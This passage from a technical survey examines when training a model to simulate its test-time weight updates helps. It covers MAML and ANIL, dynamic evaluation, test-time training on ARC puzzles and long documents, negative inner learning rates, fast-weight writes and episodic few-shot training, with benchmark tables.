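Convexity may explain why the static method does so well. Once the features are frozen, adapting means fitting a linear classifier, which is a convex problem. Tian and colleagues fit a new classifier for every task, so it has no trained starting point. End-to-end training can then help only by producing better features, and in this comparison it didn't. Ordinary training may even have an advantage, because each step contrasts an image with all 64 classes rather than the five in a five-way task.

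### What MAML's inner loop was doing

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) studied how much of a MAML network changes when it adapts. They trained a network of four convolutional layers and a final classifying layer with ordinary MAML, then froze more and more of the layers at test time. Freezing all four convolutional layers reduced accuracy on mini-ImageNet only from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent on one-shot tasks and from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent on five-shot tasks.

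They also compared each layer's output before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means equivalent outputs. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the final layer below 0.5. From early in training, the inner loop fitted a new classifier and left the features almost unchanged.

ANIL, short for "almost no inner loop", uses the inner loop only for the final layer, both in training and at test time. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 20 characters per task on Omniglot.

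| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 1 image | Mini-ImageNet, 5 images | Omniglot, 1 image | Omniglot, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 46.9 | 63.1 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
| ANIL | 46.7 | 61.5 | 96.2 | 98.0 |

ANIL also matched or outperformed MAML on three simulated control tasks. Its training iterations ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML's, and its adaptation at test time ran 4.1 times as fast. After training, Raghu and colleagues could discard the final layer and classify new images by comparing their features with those of the labelled images.

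ANIL is still end-to-end training, though for a smaller update, because it adapts the final layer to every training task and its outer loop minimises the adapted loss. When Raghu and colleagues trained on all the tasks at once with nothing specific to each task, the features were worse than those of a network with random weights. Their experiments show that few weights need to change at test time, which isn't quite an argument for static training. The case for training the features statically rests on the work of Chen, Tian and their colleagues.

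Later evidence is mixed. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) concludes from a large set of experiments that researchers can "completely" disentangle the training algorithm from the adaptation algorithm and design each on its own. This may well be true of image classifiers that adapt by fitting a new last layer, but it cannot be true of every problem, because the best starting point in the two-task quadratic example depended on the updates.

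The answer could be different if the features themselves have to change. According to *Meta-ticket* (2022), BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different dataset. BOIL is the reverse of ANIL: its inner loop updates the feature layers but not the classifier. However, all three methods are trained end to end, and the static baseline did best under such a shift in the tests of Chen and colleagues.

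### Dynamic evaluation

A language model that continues training on the text it is reading has to learn the names, vocabulary and style of one document rather than new classes. Krause and colleagues obtained some of the largest gains from doing this with a model trained in the ordinary way. They used a recurrent network and updated all its weights after scoring each short segment of text. They divided each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient on the training data and added a decay term that pulled the weights back towards their trained values.

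Updating the weights at test time lowered perplexity from about 66 to 44.3 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and from about 58 to 51.1 on the Penn Treebank, a set of newspaper articles. These are reductions in loss of about 0.40 and 0.12. The same architecture had reached 52.0 and 52.8 with a cache of recently used words, so the weight updates helped more on both datasets.

Dynamic evaluation helps newer models less. In the tests of Clark and colleagues, it reduced the loss of Transformer-XL by only 0.09, though on different texts. It still performed as well as their end-to-end layer, so a static model can sometimes make up for not having been trained to adapt by changing more weights. *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to large language models and examines how quickly they adapt, how the benefit depends on drift in the data, and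 how much extra computation the gradients require. Rannen-Triki and colleagues argue that adapting the weights and reading a longer context are two ways of conditioning the model on earlier tokens.

### Puzzles that come with worked examples

An ARC puzzle gives a solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in each pair, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new input. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used each puzzle's pairs as a training set. They held out one pair at a time and trained the model, by updating a low-rank adapter, to predict that pair's output grid from its input grid and the remaining pairs. They also rotated and reflected the grids to get more training examples.

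With a model of 8 billion weights, the method solved 53 per cent of the ARC puzzles in the public validation set. Training on each puzzle raised accuracy to as much as six times that of the same fine-tuned model without this step. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, the method scored 57.8 per cent with ten examples per task, compared with 50.5 per cent when the model only read the examples. Larger reasoning models have since solved many more ARC puzzles, but the gain from adaptation is still one of the largest reported for a language model.

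Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned the static model on similar puzzles, a step they list among those the method needs. This fine-tuning taught the model the kind of task it would meet, but it did not simulate the test-time updates, so the outer loop was still static. The worked pairs also come with correct answers, so the model adapts on the same kind of prediction it will have to make.

### Updating only the queries

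Long documents don't come with worked examples. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, argue that a static model can nevertheless fail to use a document it has in full, because its attention spreads too thinly. Attention gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If $m$ irrelevant tokens score within $\Delta$ of the relevant one, the relevant token's share is at most

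$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If a relevant token's attention score is 5 higher than the scores of 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it receives at most 13 per cent of the attention. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, its share is 1.5 per cent. To keep that share constant in the worst case, the score gap has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. A static model can write out intermediate reasoning in thinking tokens before it answers, but each thinking token uses the same attention weights and so may also take in very little of the relevant passage.

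Bansal and colleagues update only the matrices that produce the queries. The model reads the document once and stores its keys and values, then takes 32 gradient steps, each on the next-token loss of a random span of 128 tokens. Because the stored keys and values stay valid, the model never has to reread the whole document. Updating all the weights would require rereading it after every step, and one full update takes about as much computation as generating 1.2 tokens for every token in the document. On a model with 4 billion weights, the query updates added about 14 seconds at every length tested, while the first reading of a 128,000-token text took 234 seconds.

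They also prove that a gradient step on the query increases the relevant token's share of attention. If $k^*$ is the relevant token's key and $\mu$ is the attention-weighted average of all the keys, the step moves the query in the direction $k^* - \mu$. But the proof is for a loss that rewards attention to the relevant token, which can be computed only if that token is known. The method instead uses the next-token loss on random spans, so whether it has the same effect has to be tested experimentally.

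The effect did appear in the synthetic tests. One test hides a faulty entry in a log of bank transfers. At 512 tokens, the thinking model found 36 per cent of the errors and the adapted model found 28 per cent. At 9,560 tokens, the thinking model found 1 per cent and the adapted model found 8.4 per cent. Over the same range, the share of attention on the faulty entry fell from 0.46 to 0.04 in the thinking model, but only from 0.42 to 0.25 in the adapted model.

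The table gives the Qwen3 models' average scores on two sets of long-document tasks. The thinking models could write 8,192 extra tokens, which Bansal and colleagues treat as the same amount of computation as the updates.

| Benchmark | Weights | Direct answer | Thinking | Query updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-v2 | 1.7 billion | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| LongBench-v2 | 4 billion | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
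| LongBench-v2 | 8 billion | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| ZeroScrolls | 1.7 billion | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| ZeroScrolls | 4 billion | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| ZeroScrolls | 8 billion | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

The paper's headline gains for the model with 4 billion weights are 12.6 and 14.1 points over answering directly. Compared with thinking before answering, the fairer baseline, the gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points. The benefit was largest on tasks where the model had to find and combine facts. Some summarisation tasks gained nothing, and on meeting summaries the adapted 4-billion-weight model scored lower than the same model answering directly.

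Two other groups have since rerun the method and found much smaller effects. Ouyang, Cai and Hu tested it as a baseline for their own method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, averaging RULER scores over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | RULER, no updates | RULER, query updates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.80 | 56.04 | +0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.60 | 65.89 | −4.71 |
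| Qwen3-4B | 81.92 | 82.53 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.55 | 68.93 | +0.38 |

With the updates, Llama answered about two more of 215 LongBench-v2 questions correctly, and Mistral about three fewer. Ouyang and colleagues didn't replicate Bansal and colleagues' experiment exactly. They used base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and cut long documents to 32,000 tokens. They also used one learning rate throughout, while Bansal and colleagues chose the best rate for each dataset. The single rate was within the range that had worked well for Qwen3-4B, but Mistral may have needed a smaller one.

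Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, did tune the learning rate. They tested two models on two benchmarks, separating shorter texts from longer ones. Across these eight settings, query updates changed the score by between −2.0 and +3.3 points, and by about half a point on average. Their Qwen model was a newer version that could reason for up to about 32,000 tokens, four times the limit in the original comparison. A model that has already reasoned that long about a document may gain less from the updates.

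### Which text to train on

Random spans of a long report are mostly irrelevant to any given question. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters using a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which scored 40.4 per cent on LongBench-v2 without adaptation. After updates on random spans, it scored 38.9 per cent. After updates on about the same number of tokens from relevant passages, which GPT-5.5 picked out with access to the correct answers, it scored 45.9 per cent. The updates were equally strong in both cases, so the choice of text determined whether they raised or lowered the score.

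No deployed system has the answer in advance, so 45.9 is a rough ceiling. In the practical version, the model reads the document and the question, then copies out up to eight passages it selects as relevant. It takes 16 steps on these passages, again changing only the queries, and answers with the full document still in its context. The table gives the scores of the same Qwen model on texts below and above 64,000 tokens.

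| Text used for the updates | LongBench-v2, shorter | LongBench-v2, longer | LongBench-Pro, shorter | LongBench-Pro, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 30.7 | 55.1 | 41.6 |
| Random spans | 43.6 | 34.2 | 55.0 | 41.0 |
| Whole document | 45.1 | 32.6 | 55.8 | 40.4 |
| Passages the model chose | 47.7 | 35.3 | 56.2 | 42.0 |

Adapting on the chosen passages beat no adaptation in every column, and did so for a Llama model too. Most gains are between 0.5 and 2 points, which may be close to the noise. The largest is 4.6 points, on the longer LongBench-v2 texts, where adapting on random spans gained 3.5 points. The choice of text therefore mattered most on the shorter documents, where random spans clearly hurt performance.

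On the longer LongBench-v2 texts, training on passages the model chose also scored higher (35.3) than training on the passages with the highest perplexity (31.9). Text can be hard to predict because of formatting or a rare name that has nothing to do with the question.

*Exploring The Effectiveness of Test Time Learning In LLMs for Long Contexts*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, reports a similar pattern on RULER. Updates reliably helped on short texts, but from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens the benefit stalled or the updates hurt performance. Weighting each token's loss by the token's relevance restored the benefit but made the model less stable. Across inputs, the gain from adapting correlated with perplexity at 0.77. The model thus seems to have more to learn from documents it predicts poorly, though Zhu and colleagues found that the passages it predicts worst within a document aren't the best ones to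 train on.

End-to-end training can learn token weights, as PERK does. A static model has to get them from somewhere else, such as its own reading of the question.

### When to adapt, and how far

The static models that adapted well started with useful features. The image classifiers could already separate classes they had never seen, and the ARC model had been trained on similar puzzles. Their updates were also unlikely to go badly wrong, because they changed only a last layer or a small adapter, or because the weights were constrained to stay near their trained values. Gains were most dependable when models adapted to labelled examples of the task itself, and least dependable when they adapted to random pieces of a long document.

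Wakayama (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training*, gives a theory that fits this pattern. It treats adaptation as a correction to the predictions of a fixed model. The model's errors on the labelled examples in the prompt are partly signal, which also applies to the question, and partly noise. Gradient descent removes these errors faster in some directions than in others. In a direction where the weights can move the predictions with strength $\lambda$, $T$ steps of size $\rho$ remove the fraction

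$$1 - (1-\rho\lambda)^T$$

of the error. The ideal fraction is $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda_*)$, where $\lambda_*$ is the ratio of noise to signal. Removing less leaves some of the signal unused, and removing more fits the noise.

If only one direction matters, adapting helps as long as the updates remove less than twice the ideal fraction. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$. If the noise is three times the signal, the ideal fraction is a quarter, which takes about three steps. Six steps still help a little, but seven or more are worse than none. If the noise is a third of the signal, the ideal is about 13 steps, and no number of steps does harm. So any fixed number of steps will be wrong for some prompts.

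When there are many directions, each one matters according to how strongly it affects the answer to the question. An update can therefore fit the examples very well and still not help, if it does so in directions that don't affect the answer. Wakayama uses this to derive a score for choosing which attention heads to update. Wakayama also proposes choosing the number of steps under which the prompt's own errors are most probable, and proves that this limits overfitting to the prompt.

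The theory assumes squared error, labelled examples, and updates small enough for the model to behave linearly. It describes ARC puzzles better than long documents, where the only labels are the next tokens. Wakayama doesn't claim that the errors of real models follow the Gaussian distribution used in the analysis.

The theory also takes the trained model as given, so it can explain why adapting a static model helps or fails, but not whether another kind of training would have been better. Akyürek, Bansal, Zhu and their colleagues leave the same question open, since none of them trained a second model for the updates they used. In the theory, end-to-end training could make a difference through the strengths $\lambda$ and their directions, which depend on the starting weights. An outer loop could adjust those weights until a fixed number of steps removed about the right share of the error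 on a typical prompt. Some prompts are noisier than others, though, so even a model trained this way might do better if the number of steps were chosen for each prompt.

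## Where matching the test-time procedure does not pay

The guarantee for end-to-end training depends on perfect optimisation, unlimited data and an exact simulation of the test-time updates. When one of these conditions fails, a simpler objective, or a training procedure deliberately made different from the test-time one, can give a better model.

### An easier objective, solved better

Gao and Sener separate two sources of error. Modelling error is what remains with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, and end-to-end training has less of it because it minimises the right loss. Optimisation error comes from limited data and compute. Let $W_N$ and $W_E$ be the exact minimisers of the naive and end-to-end objectives, and $\hat W_N$ and $\hat W_E$ the starting points that training actually finds. Their adapted losses differ by

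$$J(\hat W_N) - J(\hat W_E) = \big[J(W_N) - J(W_E)\big] + \big[J(\hat W_N) - J(W_N)\big] - \big[J(\hat W_E) - J(W_E)\big].$$

The first bracket is the extra loss from minimising the wrong objective, and the last is the extra loss from minimising the right one imperfectly. Neither can be negative. Naive training does better whenever the last bracket exceeds the sum of the other two.

For non-convex losses, Gao and Sener compare how many samples stochastic gradient descent needs to shrink the objective's gradient to length $\epsilon$. The known bounds are of order $1/\epsilon^4$ for the naive objective and $1/\epsilon^6$ for MAML, so under these bounds halving $\epsilon$ takes 16 times as many samples for the naive objective and 64 times as many for MAML. MAML is harder partly because the analysis defines its inner step with the exact gradient of each task's loss, while training estimates that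 gradient from only $N$ examples. The average loss after a noisy step differs from the loss after an exact one. In Gao and Sener's bound, this error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, and taking more outer steps does not remove it.

Tandon and colleagues' objective for text doesn't have this problem, because their model takes the same noisy steps at test time and the objective should include that noise. The $1/\epsilon^6$ rate is therefore a poor guide to language models, though their outer loop can still be hard to optimise for other reasons.

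Gao and Sener also simulated regression tasks with one weight, where both objectives can be solved exactly and error comes only from limited data. Each task's optimum is a random number between 0 and 2 and equals the task's curvature, so steeper tasks have larger optima. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.5, the formulas for quadratic losses give a starting weight of 1.33 for naive training and 0.80 for end-to-end training. The losses after adaptation are 0.037 and 0.013, respectively.

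End-to-end training can lose this advantage when the training set is small. The inner step reduces the curvature of the end-to-end objective to a sixth of the naive objective's, so the same label noise moves its minimum further. If the outer loop scores 20 examples in all, label noise alone gives the end-to-end estimate a standard error of about 0.55, as large as the distance between the two ideal starting points. Naive training needs no examples for adaptation, so it can use 40, and its standard error is about 0.16. In the simulations, end-to-end training was almost certain to give the lower adapted loss when there were many tasks and many examples per task, but the naive start was often better when there were few of both.

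The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, where samples are hard to collect. Gao and Sener trained controllers for simulated robots on four locomotion and four object-manipulation benchmarks, giving naive training and MAML the same number of simulator steps. At test time, each controller adapted to a new task with up to five updates. Naive training did better than MAML or about as well on five benchmarks. MAML did better on two others, but only after long training and at least one update. On the last benchmark, which had the most varied tasks, the better method changed as training went on.

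MAML also did better in most environments with TRPO, an algorithm that strictly limits how far each update may change the controller, than with PPO, which only penalises large changes. Gao and Sener take this as a sign that optimisation was the bottleneck, since the objective was the same. The experiments compare the methods at a fixed budget, so MAML might still overtake naive training on more benchmarks with longer training.

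### Scoring on examples the model has already learned

As a model reads a text, it keeps reaching new examples to be tested on, but a task with a fixed set of labelled examples provides no new ones. End-to-end training therefore normally splits the set into one part for adapting and one for scoring, so neither step can use all the data.

*How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares this with a method that adapts on all $n$ examples of a task and then measures the loss on the same examples. In both methods, the inner loop minimises the task's loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the starting point, much as in the implicit-gradient method.

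In general, the method without a split minimises the wrong objective. If the penalty is negligible and the model has more weights than the task has examples, it can fit the examples perfectly from any starting point, so the training loss is always zero and cannot be used to tell which start is best. Bai and colleagues also construct tasks with a single weight for which the method's starting point is suboptimal for every positive $\lambda$, even with infinitely many tasks.

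The ranking reverses when the data really come from linear models with no label noise. If all tasks share the same input distribution, the best starting point is the mean of the tasks' true weights, and both methods aim at it. They differ only in how accurately they estimate it from $T$ tasks. For Gaussian inputs with $d$ dimensions, the squared error is approximately a constant times $1/T$. With the best settings and $\gamma = d/n$, the constant for the split method is $1+\gamma$. For the method without a split it is at most

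$$\max\left(1 + \tfrac{5}{27}\gamma,\ \tfrac{5}{27} + \gamma\right),$$

which is always smaller. With as many examples per task as weights, the constants are 2 and 1.19, so the method without a split needs about 40 per cent fewer tasks for the same accuracy.

The best split puts every example in the scoring part and none in the adaptation part, with a penalty so strong that the weights stay at their starting point. This setup is equivalent to the naive objective. Simulating adaptation on separate data only adds error here, because it doesn't change the target.

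Adapting and scoring on the same data helps because it can weight tasks more evenly. Each method's estimate is a weighted average of the tasks' true parameters. In each direction, naive training weights a task by the variance $s$ that its few inputs happen to have, so chance differences in $s$ make the average uneven. Adapting and scoring on the same data changes the weight to $\lambda^2 s/(s+\lambda)^2$, which varies much less around $s = \lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, tasks with variances of 0.5 and 2 get equal weight, whereas naive training weights the second four times as heavily as the first.

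Bai and colleagues then used a deep network to test both methods on photographs, a setting where none of these assumptions hold. The table gives accuracy on mini-ImageNet in per cent.

| Method | 5 classes, 1 image | 5 classes, 5 images | 20 classes, 1 image | 20 classes, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 48.8 | 63.6 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| No split | 50.8 | 67.4 | 21.2 | 34.3 |

On tieredImageNet, the method without a split was better by 6.4 points on average. Some of this gain may come from the size of the adaptation set. Each training task had six images per class, so with an even split, the split method adapted to three images per class and the other method to all six. At test time, both adapted to five. The method without a split measured the wrong loss, but its adaptation set was closer in size to the one used at test time.

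### Why the best training rate can be negative

Even when the test-time learning rate is known, end-to-end training can reach a lower test loss by using a different rate in the inner loop. *Meta-learning with negative learning rates* (Bernacchia, 2021) calculates the test loss of MAML on linear regression tasks when the two rates may differ. Every task has Gaussian inputs with the same distribution, noisy labels, and true weights scattered around a common mean. The inner loop takes one step, and the outer loop trains to convergence. The best test-time rate is always positive, but the best training-time rate is always negative when the model has more weights than the outer loop has examples to score. The simulated update then moves the model away from the task's solution.

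A one-weight version shows why. Suppose that each task has one example for the inner step, with label $c + z_1$, and one for scoring, with label $c + z_2$, where $c$ is the task's optimum and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are noise. A step with rate $\eta$ moves the weight from $w$ to $(1-\eta)w + \eta(c+z_1)$. Setting the loss on the second example to zero and solving for $w$ gives

$$w = c + \frac{z_2 - \eta z_1}{1-\eta}.$$

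The rate $\eta$ doesn't affect the target $c$, only the noise around it. With $\eta = 0$, the error is $z_2$, the noise in a single label. With $\eta = 0.5$, the error is $2z_2 - z_1$, which has five times the variance of a single label. The step moves the weight halfway to the first label, so the starting point must move twice as far to correct any remaining error, which doubles the effect of noise in the second label. The best rate is $\eta = -1$, where the error is $(z_1+z_2)/2$ and has half the variance of a single label.

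At that rate, $w$ is the average of the two labels, which is also what naive training on both examples gives. So in this small case, the negative rate works by recovering the information in the adaptation example, which a rate of zero discards. Bernacchia notes that the adaptation data could be added to the scoring data when the rate is zero, but does not include that comparison. The comparison could matter, because in the paper's main example each task has 30 examples for the inner step and only two for scoring.

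The full formula has the same structure. For a model with $p$ weights and $n_t$ adaptation examples per task, the test loss depends on the training rate $\alpha_t$ through

$$\frac{1+\alpha_t^2\,p/n_t}{(1-\alpha_t)^2 + \alpha_t^2\,(p+1)/n_t}.$$

The numerator is the label noise, including noise that enters through the inner step, and the denominator measures how strongly the starting point still affects the adapted prediction. At $\alpha_t = 0$ the ratio is rising, so a slightly negative rate always beats no inner loop. In the main example, with 60 weights, three training tasks and a test-time rate of 0.2, the formula gives these test losses:

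| Training rate | −1.01 (best) | 0 | 0.2 (matched) | 0.49 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.740 |

Matching the rates is worse than removing the inner loop, though the differences are small next to the 0.5 that label noise makes unavoidable. The outer loop in this example also starts at exactly the right point, so training on a few noisy examples can only do harm. With no training at all, the formula gives 0.655. The negative rate helps in this example mostly by limiting that harm.

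The effect of the training rate disappears as the number of tasks grows, because all the tasks have equal curvature and the best starting point is the same at every rate. End-to-end training therefore has no modelling advantage here to offset its noise.

The effect of the training rate is less simple when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. *Provable Generalization of Overparameterized Meta-learning Trained with SGD* (Huang, Liang and Huang, 2022) derives a bound in which a higher training rate amplifies noise in the directions that training has learned well and damps it in those it has barely begun to learn. In the paper's simulations, the error rose and then fell as the rate went from negative to positive.

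In *Understanding Benign Overfitting in Gradient-Based Meta Learning*, Chen, Lu and Chen (2022) study linear models with more weights than training examples. They find that MAML and its implicit-gradient variant are more likely to overfit than a single shared model trained without adaptation, and that differences between the tasks' data increase the risk.

Bernacchia also found that the best training rate was negative in one neural network, a two-layer model that learned quadratic functions. The best training rate was −0.0075, and the network adapted at test time with a rate of 0.01. It had far more weights than training examples, and Bernacchia cautions that negative rates may fail in smaller nonlinear models or on data with more complex structure.

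### Training with one write and deploying another

Limited data can justify a simpler objective, and limited compute can justify simulating a cheaper update than the one the model will use. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* does this with released language models. Like Feng and colleagues, the method uses the output matrices of some MLPs as fast weights. The matrix $W$ normally multiplies an activation vector $z_t$ for each token $t$. The method pairs $z_t$ with a target

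$$v_t = P\,h_{t+1},$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is the vector that enters the same MLP at the next token, and $P$ is a matrix that the outer loop trains. After the update, the MLP should produce something closer to $v_t$ when it receives $z_t$.

During continued pre-training, the model reads a text in chunks of 1,024 tokens. After each chunk, it adds $\eta\sum_t v_t z_t^\top$ to $W$ and uses the updated matrix for later chunks. A running sum of these updates gives the weights for every chunk in parallel, as in the method of Feng and colleagues.

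At test time the model reads the whole prompt with its weights unchanged. It then computes one correction from the last 8,192 tokens at most. With the activations as the columns of $X$ and the targets as the columns of $Y$, the correction is the solution of a ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large changes:

$$\Delta W = (Y - WX)\,X^\top\,(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

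The model adds a tenth of this to $W$, or less if the change would be too large, generates its answer, and then restores the original weights. The correction therefore affects the answer tokens but not how the model processes the prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues tested what each part of the formula contributes. The additive version drops the inverse matrix at the end, and another version keeps it but sets $\lambda$ to almost zero. The table gives average RULER scores on texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

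| Write after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, no write | 55.8 | 81.9 |
| Additive | 12.6 | 71.2 |
| Least squares, almost no penalty | 56.1 | 85.9 |
| Least squares with penalty | 59.7 | 86.0 |

The additive write fails because it changes each output in proportion to how often the activation occurs. Suppose one activation occurs 100 times in a prompt and another, at right angles to it, occurs once, and the output for each should rise by 1. The additive write raises the first output by 100 and the second by 1. Scaling the write down leaves the ratio at 100 to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, ridge regression raises the outputs by 0.99 and 0.5, because the inverse matrix divides each direction by its number of occurrences plus $\lambda$.

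The experiment behind the drop to 12.6 didn't deploy the update used in training, so the drop is weaker evidence against deploying that update than it looks. In training, the model wrote after every chunk, and later chunks adjusted to the changes. Training also used the plain target $v_t$, while the ablation uses the difference between the target and the current output. For these two models, training divided each chunk's write by its largest stretching factor, which keeps any one write from dominating. The ablation instead adds up the whole prompt and applies the result at once. Both the additive and the least-squares deployment therefore differ from training.

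The activations, the targets, the matrix $P$ and the choice of layers are the same during training and at test time. The outer loop trained $P$ through the additive writes, and without that training the targets would be nearly random. The model therefore learned what to store through these writes, which take little compute, and regression then stored it better at test time.

The experiments do not show how well a fully matched version would perform. One such version would keep the chunk-by-chunk additive writes at test time. The nearest evidence comes from the method of Feng and colleagues, which uses additive writes with targets built from several neighbouring tokens. Ouyang and colleagues retrained it on the same data with the same layers and chunk size, and it scored 51.8 on the Llama model. That is 1.8 points above a static model with the same continued training, but 4 points below the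 released model, which the additional training had harmed. The other matched version would train through the ridge regression, as MetaOptNet does with its classifier. Ouyang and colleagues simulate a simpler write because training through the regression would give up the running sum.

They also give no score for the trained model with its writes switched off, so the 9.8-point difference between their method and the static control on Llama combines the effects of training with fast weights and of the final write.

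### More steps than in training

In other models, a much smaller departure from the training procedure worsens results. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) increased only the number of inner steps at test time in models with the key-value layers of Zhang et al. The extra steps reduced the inner loss, so each layer reproduced its values from its keys more accurately. But results got steadily worse, both in language modelling and in a vision task, rendering a scene from a new viewpoint.

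If these layers worked by memorising keys and values, better memorisation should have helped. Liu and colleagues argue that the layers do something else. When the last layer of the fast-weight network is a plain matrix $W$, one gradient step on a key $k$ changes the output for a query $q$ to

$$o = \phi'(q)\,\big(W + \phi(k)^\top g(k)\big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the earlier layers before and after the step, and $g(k)$ is the learning rate times the negative gradient of the inner loss with respect to the network's output. This has the form of linear attention, a cheaper relative of ordinary attention that adds up products of keys and values in a matrix of fixed size. The inner loop determines which vectors act as keys, values and queries, and the outer loop trains the rest of the model to work with those vectors. Extra steps change them, so the rest of the model receives inputs it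 wasn't trained on.

Liu and colleagues also reversed the sign of the inner update, so that every step increased the inner loss, and retrained the models from scratch. Perplexity fell from 16.43 to 16.19 in the language model, and accuracy rose from 79.3 to 79.6 per cent in an image classifier with a similar layer. The rendering model got very slightly worse.

These near-ties are not very surprising, because models that climb the inner loss can compute exactly the same functions as models that descend it. The inner loss in these models is minus the dot product of the network's output and the value $v$, so increasing it for $v$ is the same as decreasing it for $-v$. The outer loop can turn every $v$ into $-v$ by flipping the sign of $\theta_V$. The direction of the inner updates matters only if someone changes it after training.

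Extra steps helped MAML's networks on sine waves and photographs because the inner loss there was the loss of the task itself, so reducing it further improved the result, at least until the network overfitted. The inner loss of a key-value layer is connected to the task only because the outer loop trained it to be, and only for a particular number of steps. A developer therefore has to choose the number of test-time steps by measuring performance on the final task, not the inner loss.

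Even with retraining, a more thorough inner loop doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues retrained the language model to update only the last matrix of each fast-weight network, perplexity fell from 16.43 to 15.93, the best result among their variants. The layer also ran about two and a half times as fast. Their theory covers only key-value layers whose fast-weight network ends in a plain matrix, so it doesn't apply to the model of Tandon and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested extra inner-loop steps on that model.

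## The general principle that training should match use

Updating the weights is only one of the things a model may do after training. Other models look up labelled examples, choose among several attempts at an answer, or rewrite their own instructions. In each case, the developer has to decide whether to include the procedure in training. The argument for including it has four premises:

1. The developer knows the procedure in advance.
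2. Training can run it, or something close to it, at an acceptable cost.
3. The outer loop can find a good minimum of the loss that results.
4. There are enough training tasks, and they resemble the tasks the model will meet.

When all four conditions hold, training on the loss after the procedure gives a model at least as good as training on the loss without it. The model is better only if the two objectives have different minima. On quadratic losses with equal curvature, for example, the minima are the same, so simulating the updates during training doesn't improve the model and can add noise.

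### Imitation tests

In an early statement of the principle, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* that "test and train conditions must match". They trained a few-shot image classifier on episodes, small imitations of the test. Each episode contains a few randomly chosen classes, a few labelled images of each, and further images of the same classes to classify. The network compares each new image with all the labelled ones, turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and totals the shares for each label. Its weights don't change at test time, so the episodes train it to classify from a few labelled images, not to update itself.

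On mini-ImageNet, the best version scored 46.6 per cent with one labelled image per class. The best baseline, an ordinarily trained network fine-tuned on the labelled images, scored 38.4 per cent. On the much larger ImageNet, Vinyals and colleagues started from a strong ordinary classifier and continued training it on episodes. Accuracy on 118 randomly chosen new classes rose from 87.6 to 93.2 per cent.

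They then held out all 118 dog breeds. Here the matched network scored 58.8 per cent, one point below the ordinary classifier. They thought this was probably because the training episodes mixed random classes, while every test task required the network to tell similar breeds apart. The training episodes matched the test's format but not its content, so the last premise failed. They suggested drawing training episodes from groups of similar classes, but left this to future work.

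*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) also argued for training in episodes, because they make training "more faithful to the test environment". A Prototypical Network averages the labelled images of each class into one point, called a prototype, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype.

Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, asked whether training in episodes helped either method. An episode divides its images into labelled examples and images to classify, and the loss uses only distances between the two groups. With 20 classes, and five labelled examples and 15 images to classify per class, a batch contains 400 images and therefore 79,800 pairs, of which the episode uses at most 30,000.

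Their alternative is neighbourhood component analysis, an older loss that compares every image in the batch with every other. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and all results use the same 12-layer design.

| Training | Mini-ImageNet, 1 image | Mini-ImageNet, 5 images | TieredImageNet, 1 image | TieredImageNet, 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Network, original episodes | 59.8 | 75.4 | 65.8 | 81.3 |
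| Prototypical Network, best episodes found | 61.3 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 82.2 |
| All pairs, no episodes | 62.6 | 78.3 | 68.4 | 83.2 |

When Laenen and Bertinetto randomly discarded pairs from the all-pairs loss, its accuracy fell to about that of episodes using the same number of pairs. So imitating the test during training worked about as well as discarding data at random. One result does favour matching training to the test. Accuracy with five images fell slightly when they kept the division into two groups but stopped averaging the examples into prototypes. They think this is because the test still used class averages.

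These networks don't adapt their weights, so there is no update for episodes to prepare them for. They only need a good measure of similarity, which they can also learn from ordinary batches. The result therefore isn't evidence against simulating weight updates, but it does show that dividing each task into examples for adapting and examples for scoring wastes data. Bai and colleagues also found this for methods that do adapt.

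### When ordinary training already matches

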